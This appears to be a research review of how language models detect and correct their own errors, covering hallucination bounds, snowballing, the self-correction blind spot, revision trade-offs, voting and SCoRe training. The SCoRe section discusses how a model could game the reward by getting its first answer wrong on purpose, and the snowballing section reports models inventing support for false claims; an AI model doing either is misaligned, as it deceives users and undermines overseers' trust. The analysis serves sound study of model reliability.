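The results show that the model's verdict was largely settled before anyone asked for it, but not that the verdict was correct. The last row matters more for self-correction. When asked to try again, the model changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. Nothing in the model's output predicted which new answers were right, but its internal numbers predicted this slightly better than chance.

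The advantage was larger in two other tests. With the smaller model Qwen 2.5 7B, the internal numbers reached 77%, compared with 57% for outside measures. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, they reached 86%, while the outside measures stayed at chance. Models therefore seem to compute some information they don't express about which errors they can fix. Using it requires access to a model's internals, which a company has for its own models but its customers usually don't.

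Using a model's internal numbers can also correct its confidence percentages without identifying more of its errors. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a small model's forecasts were right only 70% of the time when it stated 93% confidence. A classifier that used the model's internal numbers cut the calibration error from 9.3 to 4.4 points. But it separated right forecasts from wrong ones no better than the stated confidence did, with an AUROC of about 76% for both.

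### Why a poor judge is also a poor writer

A theorem by Kalai and colleagues links a model's error rate in writing to its error rate in judging statements. Judging here means using the model's probabilities to separate |V| valid statements from |E| plausible errors, counting a statement as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|. The error rate in writing is at least twice the error rate in judging, minus |V|/|E| and δ, where δ is the difference between the total probability of the accepted statements under the model and under its training text.

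To see why, suppose the sorter wrongly accepts a tenth of the errors in E. The model gives each of these accepted errors a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least 10% of what it writes.

Suppose the sorter also rejects valid statements that make up 30% of the training text. When δ is small, the model puts about 30% of its probability on rejected statements. Little of this can go to valid statements, because each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and all of them together have at most |V|/|E|. Nearly all of the 30% must therefore go to errors, which brings the model's error rate to at least about 10% + 30% = 40%. The factor of 2 arises because the sorter's error rate on the even mix is the average of 10% and 30%, or 20%, rather than their sum.

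The bound can be very close to the true error rate. For example, a model with no information about one person's birthday might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability is slightly below that, so the sorter rejects them all, including the right one. It gets the valid half of the test wrong, for an error rate of 0.5, and δ is 0 because it accepts nothing. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate of 364/365 is also 99.7%.

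The theorem assumes that the training text contains only valid statements, that the set of plausible statements is finite, and that every one is either valid or an error. The test samples its errors uniformly at random from E. The inequality holds for any δ but is informative only when δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes δ small, because otherwise the model could reduce its training penalty just by scaling the probabilities of all accepted statements up or down. Later training can undo this. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers.

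Finished chatbots can therefore escape the bound. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never produce a false claim. The theorem also shows only that a model must write errors if its probabilities sort true statements from false ones badly. A model may still write errors when its probabilities sort them well, and a check could help in that case. Even for the unknown birthday, where checking could not find the right date, the evenly spread probabilities show that any date would be a guess, and the model could use that information to abstain.

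### Errors that look like knowledge

Self-checking is hardest when the model assigns most of its probability to a wrong answer. If the pharmacy's chatbot says "no known interaction" every time someone asks about Corvatine and Selmoxin, its samples all agree and their semantic entropy is zero. Its internal numbers may also resemble those it produces when it answers correctly.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well several methods find such errors. It called an error self-consistent if a model's most probable answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. The table averages the paper's AUROC results for four open models on two sets of questions.

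| Method | Errors that vary | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 75% | 56% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 79% | 66% |
| Semantic entropy | 88% | 46% |
| Classifier on internal numbers | 91% | 81% |
| Same classifier, trained on the other question set | 89% | 75% |

Every method was worse at detecting repeated errors, but only semantic entropy did worse than chance. That result follows almost automatically from how Tan and colleagues defined repeated errors, as errors on which all the samples agreed. Some correct answers vary a little between samples, so semantic entropy scores them as more likely to be wrong than the repeated errors. The drop in the other methods is more informative because the definition didn't guarantee it.

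The likely reason is that the model uses the same learned associations to write an answer and to judge it, so whatever made a wrong answer probable also makes it look right on review. Tan and colleagues suggest that these errors come from common misconceptions in the training text or biases from later training, but they have not established this.

Larger models may not solve this problem. Across Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Sampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make. These models date from 2024, so the trend may differ in current ones. But GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90% to 100%, so its confidence ratings also do little to help users find its mistakes.

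Different models often repeat different errors. Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer on some questions, and Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of them. A second model may therefore detect errors that the first cannot.

### Defending a claim it can recognise as false

A model may also fail to use knowledge it has. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. Both models nearly always answered "yes" or "no" before doing any reasoning. On average, ChatGPT got only 40% of the questions right and GPT-4 only 17%. The models then invented support for their wrong answers. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9685.

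In a new session, Zhang and colleagues asked each model about its false claim alone, for example whether 9677 is divisible by 13. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87%. They use the term "hallucination snowballing" to mean that once the opening "no" is in the context, the model continues with text that fits it, even when that text is false.

The models may have known less than these percentages suggest, because the researchers asked only about false claims, and a model that tended to say "no" would have seemed good at recognising them. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer made the models much more accurate, which supports the idea that answering too early caused many of the errors. But a mistake in an early step could still lead to others.

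*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found a related effect in longer answers by newer open models. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported when the previous claim was. The ratio rose with model size and stayed above 1 in answers that mixed true and false claims, a comparison meant to reduce the influence of difficult topics.

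The 8-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the smallest model after both supported and unsupported claims, although Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable. After a supported claim, the next one was unsupported 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% in the larger one. Multiplying these rates by the ratios gives about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim, so one mistake raised the risk of another by more in the larger model.

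False claims that directly followed another false claim were also harder to detect. Their semantic entropy was about 30% lower than that of the false claim that started the run. They were nearly four times as common, so a detector that works well on the first error in an answer may miss many of the rest.

### The self-correction blind spot

Snowballing suggests that a model judges a claim differently when the claim is part of its own answer. Tsui (2025) tested this in *Self-Correction Bench* by putting the same errors in two places. In one version, the user's message contained both the question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the wrong answer began the model's own reply, and the model continued from there. The table shows how often, on average, 14 open models without reasoning training reached the right answer.

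| Type of question | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the model's reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| School mathematics | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder mathematics | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Tsui defines the blind spot as the share of this ability that disappears when the error is in the model's own reply:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

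For the school mathematics averages, that is 1 − 18/88, or about 80%. Across all the models and tests, the average was 64.5%.

The effect of adding "Wait" shows that the models could fix many of these errors. Tsui attributes the failure to training examples, most of which are polished answers without words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. Training one model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models, whose training contains many such examples, had little or no blind spot.

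Models in the experiment may treat their own claims more leniently because they wrote them, or they may leave errors uncorrected because of where the errors appear. A model writes a new reply after an error in the user's message, but an error in its own reply often comes where it would normally stop writing. A model that stops after "The answer is 3" has not necessarily judged the answer to be right. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the two explanations.

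Evidence from newer models is limited, partly because most companies don't let outsiders write the start of a model's reply. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, had an average blind spot of 41%. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that presenting a model's claim as someone else's made it flag more errors, and that this worked better than telling it to distrust itself. The gains were mostly in standard assistants, since models that already found most of the errors had little room to improve. The paper tested only 30 cases in each setting.

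Tsui planted the errors behind the 64.5% figure, so it also doesn't estimate how often models miss errors they could fix in ordinary use. When Tsui put small models' own mistakes in the user's message, the models corrected only 4% to 11% of them. This is a minimum for the share they could have caught, since a direct request to check might have revealed more. But it suggests that moving an answer to a new context won't be enough to expose most of a small model's real mistakes.

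## Does asking a model to check its answer first reduce errors?

Telling a model to check its answer reduces errors when answers are easy to verify, as in a logic puzzle. On many other tasks, checking changes little, and sometimes it introduces more errors than it fixes. Even where checking helps, asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer may reduce errors more with the same amount of computation.

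Suppose the pharmacy has its chatbot check its draft answer about Corvatine and Selmoxin for mistakes, then write a final version. The model gets no drug label, search results or user complaint to help it. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction, because the same model checks and revises the answer without new information. It is popular partly because it takes only an extra instruction.

### Early gains and where they came from

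In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan, Tandon and colleagues had a model write an answer, comment on it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average. In one task, ChatGPT had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words, and its score for including them rose from 44% to 67%.

The exception was school mathematics, where GPT-3.5 didn't improve and ChatGPT and GPT-4 each gained 0.2 points. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was that everything looked good. Some of the largest gains on other tasks were in how often judges preferred the revised text, such as a livelier reply in a conversation. The 20-point average gain is therefore a poor guide to how many false claims self-checking would catch.

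Other early methods reported large gains on questions with right and wrong answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that these gains depended on an answer key, which the software used to ask for revisions only when an answer was wrong. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with the key and then without it, so that in the second case the model had to decide whether to change its answer. The table shows the percentage of right answers, with up to two rounds of revision.

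| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the answer key | Revised without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

If a model uses an answer key to decide which answers to change, it will never change a right answer to a wrong one. On a multiple-choice test, even replacing each wrong answer with a random alternative would improve its score. But this method has little practical use, because anyone who has the answer key doesn't need the model to answer the questions.

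GPT-3.5's sharp drop on the common-sense questions was probably due partly to the instruction to review its answer and find problems with it, which implies that there are problems. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly worked out that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. When asked to find problems, it wrote that it had made a mistake and abandoned the right answer. Milder wording didn't reliably help. Llama 2's score in school mathematics fell from 62% to 43.5% in one round when it was asked to report any serious problems, but only to 58% when it was asked to verify the answer and explain. On the common-sense questions, its score fell further with the request to verify, from 64% to 24%, than with the request to report problems, which lowered it to 37.5%.

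Huang and colleagues also retested the word-inclusion task from *Self-Refine*. The original instructions didn't clearly require the model to use all the words, but the feedback step pointed out missing ones. When the researchers stated this requirement in the initial instructions, GPT-3.5 scored 81.8% on its first attempt and 75.1% after self-correction.

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for the same faults across the literature up to May 2024. Some studies had used the answer key in the feedback. Others had made the first answer worse than it needed to be, for instance by not telling the model to avoid harmful content and then asking it to remove that content. Setting these studies aside, they found no major study in which prompting a model to criticise its own answers was enough to improve them on general tasks, except where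 checking is unusually easy. They also found wide agreement that models can fix an answer once they have reliable feedback. The difficulty therefore lies in producing that feedback, which fits the evidence that models miss many of their own errors.

### When a second look pays

A revision can change accuracy in only two ways, by making a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. Let A be the share of first answers that are right. Call the recovery rate R and the harm rate H. Wrong answers make up 1 − A of the total, and a fraction R of them become right. Right answers make up A, and a fraction H of them become wrong. So

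change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

The revision helps only if the first term is larger than the second. Solving for A gives the break-even point:

A < R/(R + H)

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports the four counts needed to tell whether self-checking reduces errors for Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a test of 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages.

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision |
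|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 2,762 | 159 |
| Wrong at first | 122 | 227 |

The model first answered 2,921 of 3,270 questions correctly, so its initial accuracy, A, was 89.3%. After checking, it fixed 122 of its 349 errors, a recovery rate of 35.0%, and changed 159 of its right answers to wrong ones, a harm rate of 5.4%. At these rates, checking breaks even when A is 35.0/(35.0 + 5.4), or about 87%. The model started above that, so its accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

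The model was more than six times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right answer to a wrong one. Its accuracy still fell, because it started with over eight times as many right answers as wrong ones. With the same two rates, a model that started at 70% accuracy would have gained nearly 7 percentage points.

For self-checking to help, the harm rate (the share of correct answers it makes wrong) must be lower for more accurate models. If checking fixes 35% of a model's errors, it raises accuracy only when the harm rate is below about 1.8% for a model that starts at 95% accuracy, and below about 0.35% for one that starts at 99%.

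Asking for further rounds doesn't get around this. If R and H stay the same from round to round, accuracy drifts towards the break-even point, where the answers fixed and the answers spoiled in each round cancel out. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the path. With T for the break-even point,

accuracy after t rounds = T + (1 − R − H)^t × (A − T)

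For Llama-3.1-70B, 1 − R − H is about 0.6, so each round would remove 40% of the remaining distance to T. Accuracy would fall from 89.3% to 88.2%, then 87.5%, and eventually settle near 86.5%. Yang and colleagues estimated the two rates from a single round for eight models on eight sets of questions, and the predicted curves closely matched the actual accuracy over five rounds. They call T an upper bound, which is true only for a model that starts below it. In one of their tests, they varied the starting accuracy, and the final accuracy was the same.

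The formula needs some care because R and H change with the questions and the instructions. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), an earlier paper by the same team, found that prompts that make a model better at fixing wrong answers tend to make it worse at keeping right ones.

### Twenty-nine models, three tests

Zhang's study is the broadest survey of the two rates so far. It covers 29 open models with up to 123 billion parameters. Besides BoolQ, it uses GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and Corr2Cause (questions about whether a list of correlations supports a causal claim). The models answered, were told to reconsider, and answered again. The median changes in the table are calculated from the study's results for each model.

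| Test | Models | Less accurate after revision | Unchanged | More accurate | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 28 | 20 | 0 | 8 | −0.6 points |
| GSM8K | 28 | 10 | 2 | 16 | +0.1 points |
| Corr2Cause | 26 | 9 | 3 | 14 | +0.1 points |

The counts overstate the harm on BoolQ, because 12 of the 20 drops in accuracy were smaller than one point. Self-checking barely changed a typical model's accuracy on any of the three tests.

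Most of the extreme results probably have little to do with catching mistakes. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model Devstral 2 fell from 91% to 30% accuracy. A model that had only become unsure would score near 50%, so Devstral 2 more likely began systematically reversing its answers or gave them in a form the scoring program couldn't read, which Zhang counts as wrong.

The largest gain on GSM8K came from Llama-3.1-8B, which rose from 17.4% to 43.0%. Revision fixed 381 wrong answers but spoiled 44 right ones, 19% of those the model had initially got right. But the starting score of 17.4% is strangely low. Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.7% on its first attempt in this study, whereas Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, measured 88.7% for the same model on 150 problems from the same test.

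This gap suggests that something in Zhang's set-up, possibly a length limit, made the first answers less accurate. In a GSM8K run whose settings are still available, the model could write at most 256 tokens, while Qwen2.5-7B's solutions in Mirzaei's experiment averaged 291. If Llama-3.1-8B had a similar limit, the second pass may have let it finish its calculations, in which case the 25-point gain would not be evidence that it can find errors.

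The study's largest gain, Qwen3-Coder-30B's rise from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause, has a similar weakness. Three other models scored exactly 84.77% on their first attempt, which is hard to explain unless they answered "no" to every question and "no" was correct that often. The revision instruction for this test was to correct an answer that the premise did not justify, which encourages models to answer "no". Qwen3-Coder-30B may simply have answered "no" more often after revision, and its score was still slightly below what answering "no" every time would apparently achieve.

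Gains were more trustworthy in models that started with decent scores. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B rose from 79.5% to 86.1% on GSM8K, fixing 48% of its errors and spoiling 4% of its right answers. As a reasoning model, it had already written out its working before its first answer. A length limit may have affected this result too. Another reasoning model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, reached its length limit on about half the GSM8K problems in the first pass, and its revision fixed 27 answers and spoiled 31.

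### Wording, and choosing when to revise

Zhang also gave 11 models the same BoolQ questions with the same first answers and varied only the instruction to reconsider, using five versions. The neutral one told the model to double-check quickly and to keep its answer unless the question contradicted it. Two others pushed the model increasingly towards keeping its answer, and two pushed it towards changing its answer.

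Average accuracy fell under all five wordings, and it fell least under the neutral one. Stronger pushes to switch led the models to abandon more right answers, and the additional errors they corrected didn't make up for the loss. Wording evidently affects how much harm a second look does, but this experiment doesn't show that any wording makes checking useful, at least on reading questions that these models mostly get right anyway.

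A more selective approach is to revise only the answers that look doubtful. Zhang trained small classifiers, called gates in the paper, to decide for each question whether to revise. They use information available after the first answer, including the probability the model gave that answer, how close the alternative came, and whether the answer was in the right format. The model revises only if the gate predicts that revision will help. Otherwise, the system keeps the first answer and avoids the computation needed for a second one.

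| Model and test | First answer | Always revise | Revise when the gate says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

A gate is meant for cases like the first row, where always revising lowered the model's score by 8.5 points. The gate let through 276 revisions that corrected wrong answers and only 106 that spoiled right ones. In the second row, nearly all the improvement came from revising rather than from the gate. In the last two rows, the gate blocked changes that would have helped.

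Gates were most useful on BoolQ, where they beat both simpler policies in 19 of 25 cases, compared with only five on each of the other two tests. The typical gain over the first answers was small on all three tests, about half a point on BoolQ. Zhang warns that most of these results can't be traced to records showing that the gates were tested on different questions from the ones used to build them. A gate tested on its own training questions would look better than it is. Building a gate also requires questions with known answers, which a pharmacy would have to write itself.

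### Puzzles whose answers are easy to check

The best results for unaided self-correction come from Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. They picked tasks where a second look seemed likely to help. One was SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver gets a list of conditions such as "x14 or x19 is true" and has to set every variable to true or false so that all the conditions hold.

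An example puzzle has 19 variables and 40 conditions. There are 2^19, or 524,288, ways to set the variables, so finding one that works can take a long search. But checking a proposed solution only means testing it against 40 short conditions.

The table compares 234 of these puzzles with 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The shares of right answers lost are calculated from the study's counts.

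| Model | Puzzles solved, before → after | Right solutions lost | Expert questions right, before → after | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 6% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 0% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 0.5% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 0.7% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 52% |
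| Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 0% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 27% |

(Gemini Pro is Gemini 3 Pro for the puzzles and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the expert questions.)

On the puzzles, revision removed about 66% of errors on average, ranging from 46% for Mistral Large to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro, which had made seven errors. Revision rarely made a correct solution wrong.

Scores on the expert questions rose too, although only the gains of DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite were statistically significant. But four of the five models abandoned more than half of their right answers, and their scores rose only because they had so few right answers to begin with. DeepSeek V3.1 fixed about 17% of its errors and changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, a model gains only if its initial score is below about 22%, and DeepSeek's was 13.5%. Guessing at random among the five options would have given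 20%, more than any of these four models scored at first. On questions this hard, a model can gain just by replacing its first choice with another. I wouldn't call that checking, and the same habit would make a chatbot that is usually right far less accurate.

Both rates improve when an answer is easy to check. If a solution breaks a condition, the model can identify that condition, which shows that the solution is wrong and roughly where to repair it. If the solution meets every condition, that is a good reason to leave it alone. A claim that two drugs have "no known interaction" contains no condition to test, so the model has to check it against the same memory that produced it.

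Stav and colleagues found signs of the same pattern within BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks. They had two other models rate how easy each task's answers are to check, and the ratings correlated with the average gain from revision (0.65, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Revision raised scores by 16 points on puzzles about who lives in which house, but lowered them by 4 points on film recommendations, where it is hard to say what would make an answer wrong.

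The objection about weak first prompts applies to parts of this study. For the open-ended tasks in the collection, the first prompt required an exact short answer, while the revision prompt allowed the model to think step by step, so some of the gain may come from that thinking. Even on the logic puzzles, only the revision prompt told the model to check the conditions one by one. Stav and colleagues made sure the revision prompts added no facts about the task, but a fairer comparison would also include the advice to check in the first prompt.

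Checking may not help when there is no clear test of a good answer, as in Codenames, one of their word games. A player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to some words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue 98.7% of the time, and its score fell slightly.

### Do stronger models make mistakes that are harder to fix?

Li (2026) argues for an "accuracy-correction paradox" in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*. Three models each attempted 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, then tried to correct their wrong solutions.

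| Model | Right at first | Errors | Fixed in one attempt | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 16.7% | 6–35% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 29.1% | 22–37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 26.8% | 20–34% |

Li's explanation is that strong models make deeper errors. According to the models' own labels, 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes were arithmetic slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. Most of DeepSeek's mistakes came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly about it. Arithmetic slips are easy to spot on rereading, but misreadings tend to survive because the model reads the problem the same way again.

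The single-attempt figures don't establish the paradox. DeepSeek's 16.7% is five errors out of 30, and its interval overlaps both of the others. The results after up to three rounds are more persuasive, at 20% for DeepSeek compared with 61% and 68% for the weaker models. But Li retried only answers already known to be wrong, so these figures leave out the right answers that the models would have changed to wrong ones.

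Problem difficulty is also a simpler explanation than deeper errors. The problems that a strong model still gets wrong are mostly hard, while a weak model's failures include many easy ones. The strong model might therefore be better at correcting errors on any given problem. To find out, researchers would have to compare how both models correct errors on the same problems.

Results from other tasks are mixed, and how hard an error is to fix seems to depend at least as much on the task as on the model. In the experiments by Stav and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest recovery rate of the five models on the logic puzzles but the lowest on the open-ended tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, at about 9%, compared with 14% to 24% for the others.

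Stronger models may also gain less from being asked to check an answer because they have already reconsidered it while working it out, which leaves fewer errors to find. When Tsui planted an error at the start of a reply, the most common next word from several reasoning models was a word that introduces a correction, such as "Wait".

Even without this evidence, we would expect self-checking to help less as models become more accurate. A model that starts at 95% accuracy can gain at most 5 points, and it would lose nearly 2 points if checking turned 2% of its right answers into wrong ones. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so how often those models change right answers to wrong ones when checking is an important open question.

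### A second look or another attempt?

A round of criticism and rewriting takes about as much computation as answering the question two more times. A fair test should therefore compare self-correction with the simplest alternative use of that computation, which is to ask the question repeatedly and take the most common answer. Kamoi and colleagues complained that many studies of self-correction omitted this comparison.

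Voting works when right answers agree and wrong ones differ, and it doesn't require the model to recognise a mistake. If a model is right 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least three of five attempts will be right 68% of the time. Two right answers can also be enough if the three wrong ones all differ.

Mirzaei ran the comparison on three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. Each model answered 150 problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The models corrected themselves using Self-Refine, with three rounds of criticism and rewriting. Mirzaei counted every token Self-Refine produced and worked out how accurate voting would be with the same number of tokens.

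| Parameters and test | One answer | Self-Refine | Voting at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3 billion, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3 billion, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7 billion, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7 billion, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

Three rounds of self-criticism left accuracy unchanged in five of the six comparisons, while using roughly five to six times as much compute as one answer. Voting did better in all six, by 3.6 to 6.3 points. Three of the six differences remained significant after a correction for testing several methods at once, including both for the largest model.

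Another of Mirzaei's experiments tested how well models choose between solutions they have already written. Each model wrote eight solutions, and then either the model chose the best one or a program chose the most common answer. Both methods used the same eight solutions, so only the method of choosing could affect the score. With the two smaller models, the program scored 5 to 17 points higher. The smallest model chose whichever solution came first about three quarters of the time. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap was only 1 or 2 points, which could be chance.

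Models get better at judging as they grow, so a much larger one might judge better than a vote, but Mirzaei didn't test models that large. The closest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who had GPT-3.5 play three debaters criticising one another's solutions. The debate used nine responses and got 83.0% of GSM8K problems right, while a vote among nine separate responses got 88.2%.

Voting needs short answers that a program can match, which rules out most letters, summaries and advice. It would also do poorly on the logic puzzles, because many different solutions can be right and few attempts will match. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with repeated attempts, but on those puzzles the obvious alternative to revision is to make several attempts and use a short program to test each one and keep one that works.

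Voting also can't remove an error that the model repeats every time, and a request to double-check probably won't either.

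## Which kinds of pre-output checking work better?

A check works better when it uses something the first attempt lacked, such as a drug's label or a program that can test the answer. Training can also improve a model's revisions, mostly by teaching it to leave right answers alone. Hiding the draft from the model during the check also helps, though the model can still confirm its own mistake. If nothing available can settle the question, the model should say it doesn't know, although most tests discourage that response.

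### Checking facts without seeing the draft

Models tend to generate text that supports claims already in their context. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* by having a model answer questions about its draft without seeing the draft. Suppose someone asks the pharmacy's chatbot for a short biography of Elin Varga, the fictional chemist who discovered Corvatine.

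1. The model writes a draft: "Varga was born in Graz in 1931, studied in Vienna and discovered Corvatine in 1968."
2. It reads the draft and writes a question about each fact, such as "Where was Elin Varga born?"
3. It answers each question in a new context that contains only that question. This time it says she was born in Linz.
4. It compares the answers with the draft, notices the conflict and rewrites the biography.

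If the draft were still in the context in step 3, its mention of "Graz" would make the model more likely to answer "Graz" again. Asking "Was she born in Graz?" would also reintroduce the claim, and Dhuliawala and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever claim a yes-or-no question contained.

They tested several versions on biographies written by Llama 65B, an early open model.

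| Method | Facts that were right | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Questions answered with the draft in view | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Each question answered separately | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Answered separately, then compared with the draft one by one | 71.4% | 12.3 |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate that the best version cut wrong facts from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, while correct ones fell only from 9.3 to 8.8. The trade-off was worse when the model had to list people of a given profession born in a given city. The most precise version cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per answer but also lost over a third of the correct ones.

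Checking a draft with separate questions depends on the model answering those questions more accurately than it writes the draft. When Llama 65B listed names, only about 17% were right, but it answered about 70% of the separate questions about those names correctly. If the model repeats a wrong answer when questioned separately, the check confirms the mistake.

### Finding the step that went wrong

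One bad step can ruin a long calculation, and rewriting all of it risks spoiling the good steps. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models write their reasoning one step at a time. If the answer seems wrong, the model looks for the first faulty step. The system then deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there without building on the error again.

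The researchers tested eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on math, science and common-sense questions. They first used an answer key to tell the models which answers were wrong, and the method produced gains of 15% to 31%. Models found errors more easily when they worked in separate steps. Depending on the model, the reasoning left after a deletion was error-free in 36% to 90% of cases, compared with 17% to 67% when the model searched the same reasoning as continuous text. Continuing from an error-free part was 2.7 times as likely to produce a right answer. These figures rely on three Claude models to locate the first error, and all three agreed only 68% of the time.

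When each model had to judge its own answers without the answer key, the method corrected 10.8% of the wrong answers and made 3.9% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, revision raises accuracy only for models that start below about 73%.

Judging also got worse over repeated rounds. The models flagged more of the wrong answers still under review but recognised fewer of the right ones. Part of this decline occurs because an answer leaves the loop as soon as the model accepts it, so later rounds contain the answers it is most inclined to doubt. The models may not have become worse judges, but any right answers still in the loop are increasingly likely to be rejected.

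Samanta and colleagues also tried check questions that the model answers without seeing its work. The model then caught 59% of its wrong answers, up only from 55%, and rejected no more right ones. Passing the model's comments about an error to later stages helped more, nearly doubling the improvement for the two GPT-OSS models. With both changes, the method matched or beat Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification in every model with at least 14 billion parameters. The main comparison did not include a vote among repeated attempts.

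### Rewarding a better second answer

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to revise, but it is hard to choose a reward that the model can't earn more easily without learning to revise. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCoRe, a method in which the model solves a problem, is told that there might be an error, and answers again. During training, a program compares both attempts with the known answer.

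If the reward only counts right answers, the model can learn to make its first attempt as good as possible and then repeat it. Kumar and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning led to this result. SCoRe therefore adds a bonus for changing a wrong answer to a right one and an equal penalty for the reverse:

bonus = α × (score of second attempt − score of first attempt)

The rewards below are calculated with one point for each right attempt and α set to 2. They leave out a term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

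| First attempt | Second attempt | Points | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |

A model could in principle get the most reward by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. First-attempt accuracy rose during training, so this doesn't seem to have happened. An earlier stage of SCoRe trains only the second attempt and keeps the first close to the original model's, so that the two attempts don't become copies of each other. Leaving out that stage cut the gain between attempts from 4.4 points to 2.2, and leaving out the bonus cut it to 2.6.

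The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition mathematics problems. The last two rows are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Before training | After SCoRe |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt right | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| Second attempt right | 41.4% | 64.4% |
| Recovery rate | 10% | 14.5% |
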